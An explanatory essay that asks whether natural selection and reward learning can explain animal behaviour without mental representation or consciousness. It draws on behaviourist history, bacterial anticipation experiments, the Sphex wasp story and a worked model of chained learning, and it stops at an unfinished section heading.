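# Does explaining behaviour require consciousness or mental representation, or are selection and learning enough?

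## What is in dispute, and the kinds of explanation on offer

Animals mostly behave in ways that suit their circumstances. They find food, avoid what has hurt them and adapt when conditions change, and some machines now do much the same. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century over what is needed to explain such behaviour. The selection-and-learning account holds that a history of natural selection and learning from reward explains all of it. The representational account holds that some behaviour cannot be adequately explained without inner states that stand for things in the world. Whether any behaviour depends on conscious experience is a separate, older question.

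The stock example is a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives, food arrives when the rat presses the lever while a light is on, and after that the rat becomes more likely to press when it is hungry and the light is on. There are at least four answers to the question why it presses:

- Its ancestors repeated whatever had brought them food, and so survived and bred.
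- Food has followed pressing in this rat's own past.
- The rat expects the lever to bring food.
- The rat feels hungry, and the feeling drives it to press.

The answer about ancestors relies on natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more common over generations because their bearers leave more offspring. Learning is a lasting change in what an individual does, or can do, that comes from its own experience. Here that experience is reward, and psychologists call it reinforcement when a reward makes the response before it more frequent.

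The answer about expectation assumes a representation, an inner state that guides behaviour because of what it stands for. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content (here, that pressing brings food) from its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, presumably some pattern of activity or connection in the rat's brain. A world model, which psychologists also call a mental model, is a larger inner structure from which an animal or machine can predict the results of possible actions. A rat could represent that the light is on without having a world model.

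Consciousness, in this dispute, means subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. A rat that is short of food can work harder to get it whether or not it feels hungry, and only the feeling is conscious. Similarly, a state in the rat might represent the position of a lever and guide the rat towards it without any experience. Experimenters cannot observe another creature's experience, so they usually test for awareness, meaning a subject's ability to report or otherwise show that it consciously noticed a stimulus or a rule.

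### Proximate and ultimate explanation

The answer about the rat's ancestors does not compete with the other three. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, made the general point in 1961 with the example of migrating birds. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains his distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. A proximate cause is an immediate influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on the concentration of a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical and explains why the organism has this trait rather than another, often by natural selection. Mayr wrote in 1961 that ultimate causes were "incorporated into the system through many thousands of generations of natural selection" (quoted in *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, The Philosophers' Magazine).

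Mayr still held this view at the end of his career. In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, he gave the example of a flycatcher that nests in the garden and leaves for South America in winter. Physiological processes start its migration, and it has those processes because evolution gave it a genetic programme that responds to falling temperature or day length. Mayr thought a full explanation needed both the physiological and the evolutionary cause, and that many heated quarrels over "the cause" of something in biology arose because one person was giving the first and the other the second.

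Selection likewise explains why there are rats that repeat what has brought them food, but it leaves open how they do so. A strengthened reflex, an expectation or felt hunger might each have served the rat's ancestors well enough to spread.

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of behaviour, made a finer division in *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963), separating four problems in studying any behaviour. Causation concerns what, inside the animal and around it, produces the behaviour now. Ontogeny concerns how the behaviour develops in the individual's lifetime. Survival value concerns how it benefits the animal, and evolution concerns how it arose in the animal's ancestry. Biologists commonly call the first two proximate and the last two ultimate. Tinbergen advised keeping the four apart and giving each equal attention, in a passage quoted by Taborsky (2014).

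Unlike Mayr's pair of causes, Tinbergen's scheme separates the rat's history of reward, which belongs to ontogeny, from its expectation of food, which belongs to causation. These two answers can therefore also both be true, since the earlier rewards changed something in the rat, and "expectation" may be the right name for that change. The answers conflict only when someone adds a further claim, for instance that rewards do nothing except strengthen the tendency to press, or that psychologists gain nothing by mentioning whatever change rewards produce. Most of the dispute is about such claims.

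The distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations is less sharp than Mayr made it. Laland and colleagues point out that it suits bird migration unusually well, because the seasons do not depend on whether birds migrate. The peacock's tail is a harder case because it evolved through the mating choices of peahens. Those choices depend partly on inherited tendencies and partly on each peahen's experience as she develops, so how peahens perceive and learn is part of the ultimate explanation of the tail. An explanation that cites selection is therefore not always free of psychology. If peahens choose by means of representations, then representations are among the causes of what selection has produced. The lever-pressing rat raises no such difficulty, because an individual rat's pressing does not alter the pressures that shaped its ancestors.

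### Four claims that get run together

People who say that selection and learning are enough may mean quite different things, and so may people who deny it. At least four claims are in play:

1. There are no representations in the animal.
2. There are representations, but citing them explains nothing that the animal's history does not already explain.
3. Some behaviour occurs only because the animal represents something.
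4. Some behaviour occurs only because the animal is conscious.

Those who think selection and learning are enough to explain behaviour may hold either that animals have no representations or that representations exist but add nothing to the explanation. If neuroscientists found a state in the rat's brain that plainly stood for the food, they would refute the first view. To refute the second, they would also have to show that the state helps explain the rat's behaviour.

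Whether explaining behaviour requires consciousness is a separate question from whether it requires representation. One could hold that the rat's expectation is indispensable to explaining its behaviour but entirely unconscious. One could also hold that the rat has no representations, and that a raw feeling of hunger, which itself represents nothing, helps cause its behaviour. Epiphenomenalists accept that conscious experience exists but deny that it has any effects.

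One position removes the dispute about expectation by holding that "the rat expects food" merely describes how the rat is disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this analytical behaviourism and associates it with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this view, an expectation is not a separate thing that could cause the pressing. The usual objection, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that translating a mental statement into behavioural terms always requires other mental words. Believing that one has a dental appointment at two o'clock disposes one to turn up at two only if one also wants to keep the appointment. Likewise, an expectation of food disposes the rat to press only if it wants food.

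### From Watson to the enactivists

Behaviourism began by rejecting consciousness as the subject of psychology. Around 1900 most psychologists studied conscious states through trained introspection, and those who studied animals felt obliged to say which animals were conscious. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, describes one criterion then in use, that consciousness arises when reflex and instinct fail to keep the organism going, and so can be inferred wherever unorganised activity turns into habit. By that standard the rat is conscious because it learned to press the lever. Watson admitted that he had once taken such arguments seriously, but he now held that one could assume consciousness present or absent in any animal without affecting the study of behaviour "by one jot or one tittle", whereas only observation could settle whether a rat learns faster with five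 trials a day than with one. He was claiming that consciousness is irrelevant to the science, which is weaker than claiming that animals have none.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner extended the complaint to inner states generally. He uses thirst as an example in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from Chapter 3 of *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). Advising someone to get an animal to drink by making it thirsty is no help without an explanation of how to make it thirsty, and that explanation makes the mention of thirst superfluous. "The objection to inner states is not that they do not exist," he wrote, "but that they are not relevant in a functional analysis", by which he meant an account of how behaviour varies with the environment. He later repeated in Chapter 6 of *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that an inner cause explains nothing until someone has explained that cause.

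On this view, representations add nothing to an explanation of behaviour. Skinner did not keep strictly to it. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Chapter 8, he warned that cognitive psychologists were misleading physiologists about what they would find inside the organism, which comes close to predicting that nothing like a representation exists there. He was more permissive about consciousness than his reputation suggests. The first mistaken belief about behaviourism that Skinner (1974) lists in *About Behaviorism* is that it ignores consciousness and feelings. He treated private thoughts as behaviour that takes place under the skin and is subject to the same causes as other behaviour.

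Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes at Berkeley, is harder to place. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, he and his co-workers argued in 1946 that a rat learning a maze acquires an expectation of food at the goal rather than a chain of responses to stimuli, a view they named expectancy theory. Two years later he wrote that something like a map of the environment forms in the rat's brain. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes the usual history, in which this was the moment a behaviourist discovered behaviour that only representations could explain. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career, and he went on describing his theoretical terms as an aid to thinking, without any commitment to real inner states. Delmore's evidence is good enough that Tolman should not be counted simply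 as a supporter of the representational account. How strongly the maze results support that account does not depend on what Tolman took them to mean.

The turn came in the late 1950s and the 1960s, with a movement that, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, "styled itself a revolt against behaviorism". In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that reward could not have taught young children to understand and produce sentences they have never heard, because they receive far too little evidence and correction. Jerry Fodor gave the representational account its most explicit philosophical defence in *The Language of Thought* (1975), arguing that a creature which chooses between actions by weighing their consequences must have some way of representing actions it has not performed and consequences that have not happened. In 1998 the philosopher Stephen Stich wrote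 that an enormous body of data made no sense without information processing in the head.

The older scepticism about representation survives among enactivists, who understand cognition as an organism's active dealings with its surroundings and resist the idea that minds work by building inner pictures of the world. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic minds, those of animals and much of our own, have no content, and that content arrives only with language and shared practices. Hutto and Myin agree with the behaviourists about representation, but enactivists tend to disagree with Watson about experience, which many of them put at the centre of their account of mind.

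### What would decide a case

One of Skinner's arguments, if it worked, would make it pointless to search for a case that settles the dispute. He argued that if the environment lawfully determines the state of the nervous system, and that state lawfully determines behaviour, then the environment and behaviour are also lawfully related, and facts about the nervous system can help explain that relation but not change it.

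The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the law relating environment to behaviour without a hypothesis about what lies between them. Two rats could have identical histories of reward, with the rewards leaving one with only a stronger tendency to press a lever and the other with an expectation of food pellets. Their behaviour would follow different laws, but watching them press for pellets would never show the difference, because both would press.

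Telling the two hypotheses apart requires a situation in which they predict different behaviour. Suppose an experimenter trains the rats, then makes the pellets worthless to them away from the lever, say by following the pellets with illness, and finally returns the lever but delivers no pellets. A rat with only a strengthened tendency to press should at first press about as much as before, while a rat that expects pellets and no longer wants them should press less.

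Testing the learning and representational accounts against behaviour works only if both sides commit to predictions beforehand, since either account can be stretched to fit nearly any result afterwards. A standard argument against behaviourism is that however often other people have rewarded me for pointing at ice cream, that history has no effect if I do not see the thing in front of me as ice cream. A learning theorist can reply that the rewards had tied my pointing to a particular look, which was missing on this occasion. Unless there is some independent check on how I see the thing, both sides have only redescribed my failure to point. The representational account is just as flexible, because one can always credit an animal with whatever belief would make sense of what it did.

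The other kind of test changes the middle link inside the animal while leaving the animal's history as it was. Both accounts allow that this will alter behaviour, but they differ over the pattern of the change. If the middle link is a stored tendency to press, weakening it should reduce pressing and need not affect anything else. If it is an expectation, altering it should change everything the rat does because of that expectation, in ways that fit the new content. For example, a rat altered to expect water from the lever should press when thirsty but not when only hungry, even though it has never received water there.

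The equivalent test for consciousness is much harder to run, because the experimenter would have to remove the experience, leave the representations and other processing in place, and then look for a change in behaviour. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with the zombie, a creature that shows all the behaviour of pain, including the internal bodily responses, but feels no pain. If the laws of nature allowed such a creature, pain behaviour would not require pain. Anyone who thinks some behaviour requires consciousness therefore has to name an effect that would disappear without the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one candidate, the idea that felt qualities contribute to arousal, attention and readiness to learn by association, all of which an experimenter can measure.

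## What natural selection explains by itself

Of the four answers to why the rat presses the lever, the one about its ancestors assumes the least about the rat. Natural selection requires that individuals respond differently to the same circumstances, that offspring tend to inherit their parents' way of responding, and that some ways of responding leave more offspring than others. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred carries a gene that makes it swim away from a common poison, and carriers leave 5 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 per cent each generation, going from 1:99 to 99:1 in about 190 generations. No bacterium has learned anything, but the population's responses now suit the environment its ancestors lived in, because cells with less suitable responses left fewer descendants.

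An inherited response can also depend on circumstances. A gut bacterium swims towards sugar because its inherited machinery makes it change direction less often while the sugar concentration is rising. Selection can therefore make creatures that never learn sensitive to their environment, but only under certain conditions.

### When it pays to follow a cue

Suppose each member of a species meets one of two environments, wet with probability 0.7 or dry with probability 0.3. Each environment has one right response, and an individual has one offspring if it makes that response and none otherwise. Individuals that always make the wet response average 0.7 offspring. Others follow a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time in either environment, and they average 0.8, minus the offspring they lose by maintaining the sense organs and nerve tissue that detect it. If that loss is *c*, following the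 cue produces more offspring only when 0.8 − *c* is greater than 0.7, so *c* must be below 0.1.

More generally, if the more common environment has probability *p* and the cue is right with probability *r*, following the cue does better than the fixed response when *r* − *c* > *p*. If the wet environment occurred 90 per cent of the time, the fixed response would average 0.9, and an 80 per cent cue would not be worth following even if *c* were zero. If the two environments were equally likely, the same cue would be worth following for any *c* below 0.3.

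Whether following the cue is better also depends on how much each correct response is worth. If a correct response in the wet environment is worth 2 instead of 1, and the probability of that environment is again 0.7, the fixed wet response averages 1.4. Cue-followers average 0.8 × (1.4 + 0.3) = 1.36. They do worse even if using the cue doesn't reduce fitness, because each mistake in the wet environment now loses 2 instead of 1.

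These averages predict which type selection favours only if individuals encounter their environments independently. If a whole generation lives through the same wet or dry year, a type that leaves no offspring in dry years dies out in the first one, however high its average. Selection may then favour parents whose offspring vary at random, so that some suit wet years and others suit dry ones.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used models of this kind to argue about why minds evolved. In *Adaptive plasticity*, a chapter of a book first published in 1996, Godfrey-Smith (2012) argues that flexible responses benefit an organism when its environment varies in ways that matter to it and the link between those variations and the cues it can detect stays stable. His broader "environmental complexity thesis" is that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment.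 Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, illustrates it with the reed warbler, whose nest may contain a cuckoo's egg that looks much like its own. A warbler does better if it is readier to reject an egg when it has recently seen a cuckoo nearby, or when it has not yet laid any eggs itself that season. Cues can also stop being reliable. Spurrett mentions artificial sweeteners, which set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar.

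Elliott Sober, another philosopher of biology, describes the same trade-off in terms of belief in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice* (2010, first printed in 1994). In his example, an organism sees a tiger and has to decide whether it is dangerous. A learner might go by whether the tiger is wagging its tail, whereas an organism with an "a priori prejudice" would believe the tiger was dangerous whatever it saw. If tigers are nearly always dangerous and trusting a dangerous one is fatal, selection can easily favour the prejudice.

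Neither argument shows that following a cue requires representation. Sober writes about believing a proposition, but the arithmetic would be the same for an animal that simply ran whenever it saw stripes. Inferring representation from flexible behaviour requires a further premise about what kind of mechanism could follow the cue.

### Microbes that prepare for what comes next

Some bacteria respond to one event as though another were about to follow, even though they have no nervous system. *Escherichia coli* lives in the mammalian gut and also in soil and water. When an animal swallows the bacterium, it warms to about 37°C and later loses access to oxygen. A cell that began switching to life without oxygen as soon as it warmed would be better prepared when the oxygen ran out.

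In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) looked for such a head start in *E. coli*. They varied temperature and oxygen separately and measured genome-wide gene activity. When warmed from 25°C to 37°C, the cells turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up genes they favour when oxygen is scarce, even though oxygen was plentiful. Across the genome, the response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to oxygen loss, compared with −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress. A general stress response is therefore an unlikely explanation.

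A fixed chemical link between the two sets of genes would produce the same pattern, so the team let the bacteria evolve in an environment that reversed the usual relationship. Oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. Within a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in the warm, oxygen-rich phase had risen by more than half. The correlation between the two responses, measured 44 minutes after warming, had dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. The link is therefore not chemically fixed, and selection can largely undo it. The experiment does not prove that the link evolved in the gut, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues concede that it might have evolved in another habitat with the same sequence.

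They also found that losing oxygen switched on the cells' heat-shock genes, which fits the idea of a forecast badly because in the gut the warming comes first. If a response had evolved to exploit the order of events, the earlier event should trigger the response to the later one, but not the reverse. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found this one-way pattern in the same species, *E. coli*, which meets the sugars lactose and then maltose as it passes along the gut. Lactose partly switched on the genes for digesting maltose, while maltose had no effect on the genes for digesting lactose.

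Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes the experiments more fully. Bacteria that had spent three hours with lactose grew a few per cent better when moved to maltose than bacteria that had not. Reversing the order of the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did starting with galactose or sucrose. Mitchell also tested three lines of *E. coli* that had lived for 500 generations with lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose had lost much of its effect on the maltose genes, although the cells still grew normally on maltose.

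Mitchell explains this with a model that weighs gains against losses, like the one for cues. Making the maltose proteins early gives a head start if maltose arrives and wastes material if it does not. If maltose follows lactose with probability *p*, selection favours early production when *p* times the net gain from the head start exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss from making the proteins unnecessarily. For the laboratory lines *p* was zero, so the link could only do harm.

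He found a similar asymmetry in wine yeast, which has to survive heat during fermentation and damage from reactive oxygen later. Mild heat followed by mild alcohol raised the cells' survival under severe oxidative stress 58-fold. For each pair of stresses he tested, exposure to the one that comes earlier in winemaking protected cells against the later one better than exposure to the later one protected them against the earlier.

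How common this is remains unclear. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, predicted which responses *E. coli* should have evolved to seven nutrients, based on where each is abundant in the gut, and found 67 per cent of the predicted responses. In one exception, galactose turns the maltose genes down, although *E. coli* meets it before maltose in the gut. The team made mutants in which galactose turned these genes up, and the mutants were 12 to 20 per cent less fit than the parent strain. They attribute this to the burden of early production outweighing its benefit. This is plausible, but the chemical they used causes mutations throughout the genome, which may account for some of the loss.

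*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports testing 203 pairs of growth conditions in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, for signs that one condition served as a warning of the other. Only two pairs passed the statistical test. In the stronger of them, the likelier explanation was that the bacterium could not distinguish free amino acids from the protein fragments in gelatin. This kind of anticipation exists, but we can't assume it just because one event tends to follow another.

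Both groups compare their findings to learning, and Mitchell borrows his terms from Pavlov's experiments with dogs. The outcome resembles learning, but no individual cell formed an association. Cells that happened to have the link left more descendants in one environment and fewer in another.

### The digger wasp

The most famous example of behaviour supposedly fixed by selection is the nesting routine of the *Sphex* wasp. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the entrance, goes in alone to inspect, comes out, and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the usual version of the story, this happened forty times in a row, which is taken to show that her seemingly thoughtful behaviour is merely mechanical. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer,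 told the story in a popular 1963 book about the brain, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it well known in cognitive science. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine of this kind.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the tale to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times without changing her behaviour, but wasps in another colony of the same species stopped inspecting after two or three trials and dragged the cricket straight in. Around 1900, George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test in America with a single wasp, which stopped inspecting after a few repetitions on each of three days. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source mentions it directly after Fabre's.

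In a more systematic study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey to up to fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back in to inspect every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought that re-entering the burrow guarded against prey getting stuck, and Walter Teschner had noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round.

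Keijzer concludes that the story misrepresents wasps, which show both fixed and flexible behaviour. This matters because people have used the wasp to show that selection can build elaborate behaviour without anything like thought. But the corrected results do not show that the wasp thinks. A wasp that stops inspecting after four trials might have noticed that the burrow was in order, or her tendency to inspect might have weakened with repetition, and the cricket test does not show which explanation is right.

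### Why a trait is common and why an individual has it

Philosophers disagree about whether selection explains what any particular wasp does. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober compared selection to a rule that admits children to a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can, since he already could when he was admitted. Sober held that selection likewise explains why a trait is common in a population, while inheritance and development explain why an individual has it.

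Karen Neander replied in 1988 that the comparison leaves out what selection does over many generations. A complex trait needs several mutations, and selection affects how likely the later ones are to occur in individuals that already carry the earlier ones. Suppose a second useful mutation occurs once in a million births, in a population of a million. If a hundred individuals in each generation carry the first mutation, the two will come together about once in ten thousand generations. Once selection has spread the first mutation to everyone, they will come together about once a generation. Neander concluded that selection helps create complex traits, and so helps explain why individuals have them.

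Sober defended his position again in 1995. The arithmetic supports Neander on where new traits come from, but whether selection explains why an individual has its traits depends on a question in metaphysics. If selection had gone differently among a wasp's ancestors, a wasp with other habits might now occupy the burrow. On the common view that no individual could have had different parents, that would be a different wasp. Selection would then explain why there is a wasp with these habits in the burrow, but not why this particular wasp has them rather than others.

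Whichever of them is right, the ancestors' history affects the wasp's behaviour today only through what she inherited and how it developed. Anyone explaining the dispute over representation still has to describe both.

### What a trait was selected for

Jerry Fodor thought selection had a deeper problem. His best-known example is the frog, which snaps at small dark things that move. Where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies, so snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things led to the same number of offspring. A breeder could have intended to select for one and not the other, but nature has no intentions. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that the theory of natural selection therefore cannot explain traits by what they were selected for.

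The standard reply relies on a distinction Sober drew in 1984. Suppose a toy sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes, and the smallest balls are all green. The balls that reach the bottom are green, but they got there because they are small. Sober would say that there was selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness. This difference is causal and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A frog snaps at its prey because the prey is small, dark and moving, and the frog benefits because the prey is nutritious.

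Fodor answered that to identify the cause, one must know what would have happened if the two properties had not occurred together. He argued that such knowledge needs general laws, and that there are none about which traits succeed, because success depends so much on circumstances. This requirement is too strong, since we can know that a stone broke a window without having a law about stones and windows. Biologists can also find out which property made a trait useful by separating the two. In the gut, warming and the loss of oxygen nearly always occur together. Tagkopoulos and colleagues separated them, and the early response faded when warming was no longer followed by a fall in oxygen.

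This reply leaves some indeterminacy. Two descriptions may pick out the same cause, or the properties may be impossible to separate by experiment, even in principle. Dennett accepts that there is sometimes no fact about which description is right. This matters little for explaining why frogs snap, but it is a more serious problem for theories that use selection to determine what an inner state represents.

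### New situations and unknown mechanisms

Selection fits responses to conditions that ancestors met repeatedly, so an individual in new conditions has only the responses it inherited. When Tagkopoulos and colleagues first put *E. coli* into the reversed environment, the cells still turned down respiration with oxygen shortly before the oxygen rose. The population recovered in under a hundred generations, which would be nearly a century for an animal that breeds once a year. No rat's ancestors pressed levers for food pellets, so selection by itself can explain at most why rats can learn to press them, not why a rat presses one now.

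Selection does not settle how the rat comes to press, and the same is true of bacteria. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) switched three lines of the bacterium between the sugar rhamnose and the poison paraquat every twelve hours for about 850 generations. Afterwards, a period on rhamnose made the evolved bacteria grow better in paraquat, which it had not done for their ancestors. Genome sequencing showed that the bacteria had evolved this response in different molecular ways. Mitchell had tried something similar with maltose and heat, but after three months his bacteria had become more resistant to heat without forming any link between the two.

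Selection affects an organism's inner workings only through the behaviour they produce and the resources needed to build and run them. If a fixed reflex and a representation led to the same behaviour in every situation a species met, the one that needed fewer resources would tend to spread.

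## Learning from reward without a model of the world

Selection can at most have made rats able to learn lever-pressing, so the pressing itself must come from something in the rat's own life. The oldest account of how this happens relies only on reward. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in slatted boxes that opened when a cat pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal, and left food outside. At first a cat clawed and squeezed at everything until it happened on the release. Its escape times fell over repeated trials, usually gradually, and Thorndike saw no sign that any cat had suddenly grasped how the latch worked. He summed this up as the law of effect. Satisfaction after a response strengthens the connection between the response and the situation, making the response more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens that connection.

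If that is all that happens, the cat need not expect anything. The food only strengthens the connection, after which the sight of the box is enough to set off the response.

### Reward as a kind of selection

Skinner thought that reward selects behaviour as the environment selects organisms. In "Selection by Consequences", published in *Science* in 1981, he described three levels of selection: natural selection acts on species, reinforcement acts on the behaviour of individuals, and a third process acts on the practices of cultures. An animal's responses vary, reward makes some of them more frequent, and the change lasts. Neither natural selection nor reinforcement requires foresight, so on this view a rat's well-adapted response is no more evidence of a plan than a well-adapted wing is evidence of a designer.

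The analogy with natural selection is incomplete, because organisms leave offspring that resemble them and lever presses do not. In 2004, J. J. McDowell, a psychologist at Emory University, began publishing computer simulations in which responses do reproduce. Each simulation starts with a population of possible behaviours, coded as strings of binary digits, and the program emits one at a time. If that behaviour earns a reward, the behaviours most like it become more likely to be parents of the next generation. Otherwise the program picks parents at random. Offspring combine their parents' digits, and a few mutate. The simulated animal responds more often as rewards become more frequent, but by smaller and smaller amounts, following the same curve that Richard Herrnstein fitted to pigeons' pecking in 1970. Selection can therefore work as a mechanism of learning, though this is not evidence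 that a brain contains a breeding population of responses.

The law of effect explains single responses that are rewarded immediately, but not how an animal learns a sequence in which only the last step is rewarded. Skinner explained such learning by conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus that precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. A dog that has often heard a click before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click. Animal trainers depend on this, but the mathematical theories of learning that psychologists wrote in the 1970s and 1980s left it out. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) restores conditioned reinforcement and argues that learning from reward, helped by inherited predispositions, may be enough to explain how most or all non-human animals come to behave efficiently.

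### The chaining model

Their model, which they call chaining after Skinner's term, describes an animal that moves between states, such as seeing a light or holding a nut. In each state it chooses a behaviour, which takes it to another state. Every state has a primary value, *u*, that the animal inherits: positive for tasting food, negative for injury, slightly negative for merely waiting. The animal also stores two kinds of number that it learns. One, *v*(*S*, *B*), is the estimated value of doing *B* in state *S*. The other, *w*(*S*), is the conditioned value of *S* itself. Suppose the animal does *B* in state *S* and finds itself in a new state, *S*′. Both numbers then change:

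change in *v*(*S*, *B*) = α × [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

change in *w*(*S*) = α × [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

In both cases the stored number moves some of the way towards the total value of the state that came next. The learning rate α, which may differ between the two equations, determines how far. A third equation turns values into choices:

probability of *B* in *S* = exp(β*v*(*S*, *B*)) ÷ the sum of exp(β*v*(*S*, *B*′)) over every available behaviour *B*′

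If β is zero, the animal chooses at random. If β is very large, it nearly always takes the behaviour with the highest value. In between, it favours higher-valued behaviours but sometimes tries others, which it must do to discover anything new.

An example shows how value moves backwards from the reward. A rat is in a dark chamber with a hanging chain and a lever. Pulling the chain turns on a light, and pressing the lever while the light is on brings a food pellet and ends the trial. The three states are the dark chamber, the lit chamber and food. Food has a primary value of 1 and the other two states have a primary value of 0. Every learned value starts at 0, and both learning rates are 0.5. In this example, the rat happens to pull the chain and then press the lever on every trial.

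On the first trial the rat pulls the chain and the light comes on. The light has no value yet, so pulling the chain gains none. The rat then presses the lever and gets food, and the value of pressing and the conditioned value of the light both move halfway from 0 to 1. On the second trial, pulling the chain turns on the light, which is now worth 0.5, so the value of pulling moves halfway from 0 to 0.5, although food has never directly followed a pull.

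| After trial | Value of pressing the lever in the light | Conditioned value of the light | Value of pulling the chain | Chance of pulling the chain next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 97% |

The last column assumes that β is 5 and that the rat's only alternative ends the trial without food, so that alternative's value stays at 0. Without conditioned values, the light would never gain any value, and the rat would keep pulling the chain half the time. The dark chamber also gains conditioned value, which would then reinforce whatever behaviour had brought the rat there.

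The rat stores how much pulling the chain is worth but nothing about what pulling it does, and it could learn everything in the table without any record that the chain turns on the light. Machine learning researchers call this kind of choice model-free, as opposed to model-based choice, which works by predicting what each action will lead to.

Enquist and colleagues also show why such a learner can end up behaving almost as well as possible. For any way of behaving, the true value of a state is the average, over the states that may follow, of the reward there plus the true value of that next state. Dynamic programming uses equations of this form to calculate the best course of action, but it requires all the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A chaining animal doesn't need these probabilities, because each experience moves its stored value for a state a little towards the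 reward that followed plus the stored value of the next state, and these changes average out over many experiences. The proof assumes that the learning rates are small and that the animal keeps exploring. In its basic form it also assumes that the animal can always tell which state it is in.

### Why sequences are hard to find

An animal can learn only from a reward it has reached, and at first it reaches one by luck. Suppose a task needs *l* correct actions in a row, the animal has *m* behaviours to choose from at each step, and any mistake sends it back to the beginning. The expected learning time is at least *m* to the power *l* attempts, or 10,000 attempts for four steps and ten behaviours.

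An animal needs far fewer attempts if it sometimes starts near the end of the task. A squirrel may find a hazelnut with a cracked shell and learn to prise it open before it has learned to crack one. If the animal enters the four-step task at a random point each time, and one reward is enough to teach a step, Enquist and colleagues' formula gives about 100 attempts instead of 10,000. Trainers cut this further, to about 40, by teaching the last step first and working backwards. Milder penalties for mistakes and inherited preferences for a few relevant actions also help. Halving the number of behaviours an animal tries cuts the possible four-step sequences to about 6 per cent of the original number.

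Experimenters have changed the starting point for black rats, which in some pine forests strip cones to get at the seeds. In Aisner and Terkel's 1992 experiment, adult rats given closed cones had not learned to strip them after three months. Some learned when given partly opened cones. Only young rats raised by skilled mothers, including foster mothers, reliably learned the whole technique. They first took seeds from the mother, then stole her half-open cones.

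Enquist and colleagues chose nut-cracking by wild chimpanzees as their hardest case. A chimpanzee must pick up a nut, put it on a stone, pick up a second stone, strike the nut and eat the kernel. Observers at Bossou in Guinea had seen inexperienced chimpanzees do about 40 different things with nuts and stones, which makes 40 to the power 5, or about 100 million, possible five-step sequences. In the simulation, a young animal had a 1 per cent chance of getting an open nut straight away, representing theft from its mother. Three-quarters of its mistakes carried no penalty, and three-quarters of its strikes broke the nut. It became proficient after about 1,500 attempts. For most of that time it rarely finished the sequence, and then it improved sharply within about 100 attempts. The underlying values had been rising gradually all along, but an observer who saw only the sudden improvement might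 have called it insight.

At one attempt a day, 1,500 attempts would take about four years, which roughly matches the age at which chimpanzees at Bossou become proficient, between three and a half and five. The match means little, because the daily rate is an assumption and the modellers chose the probabilities to fit the observations. But the simulation does show that a one in 100 million chance of producing a sequence at random isn't enough to rule out learning it from reward.

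### Mistakes that the model predicts

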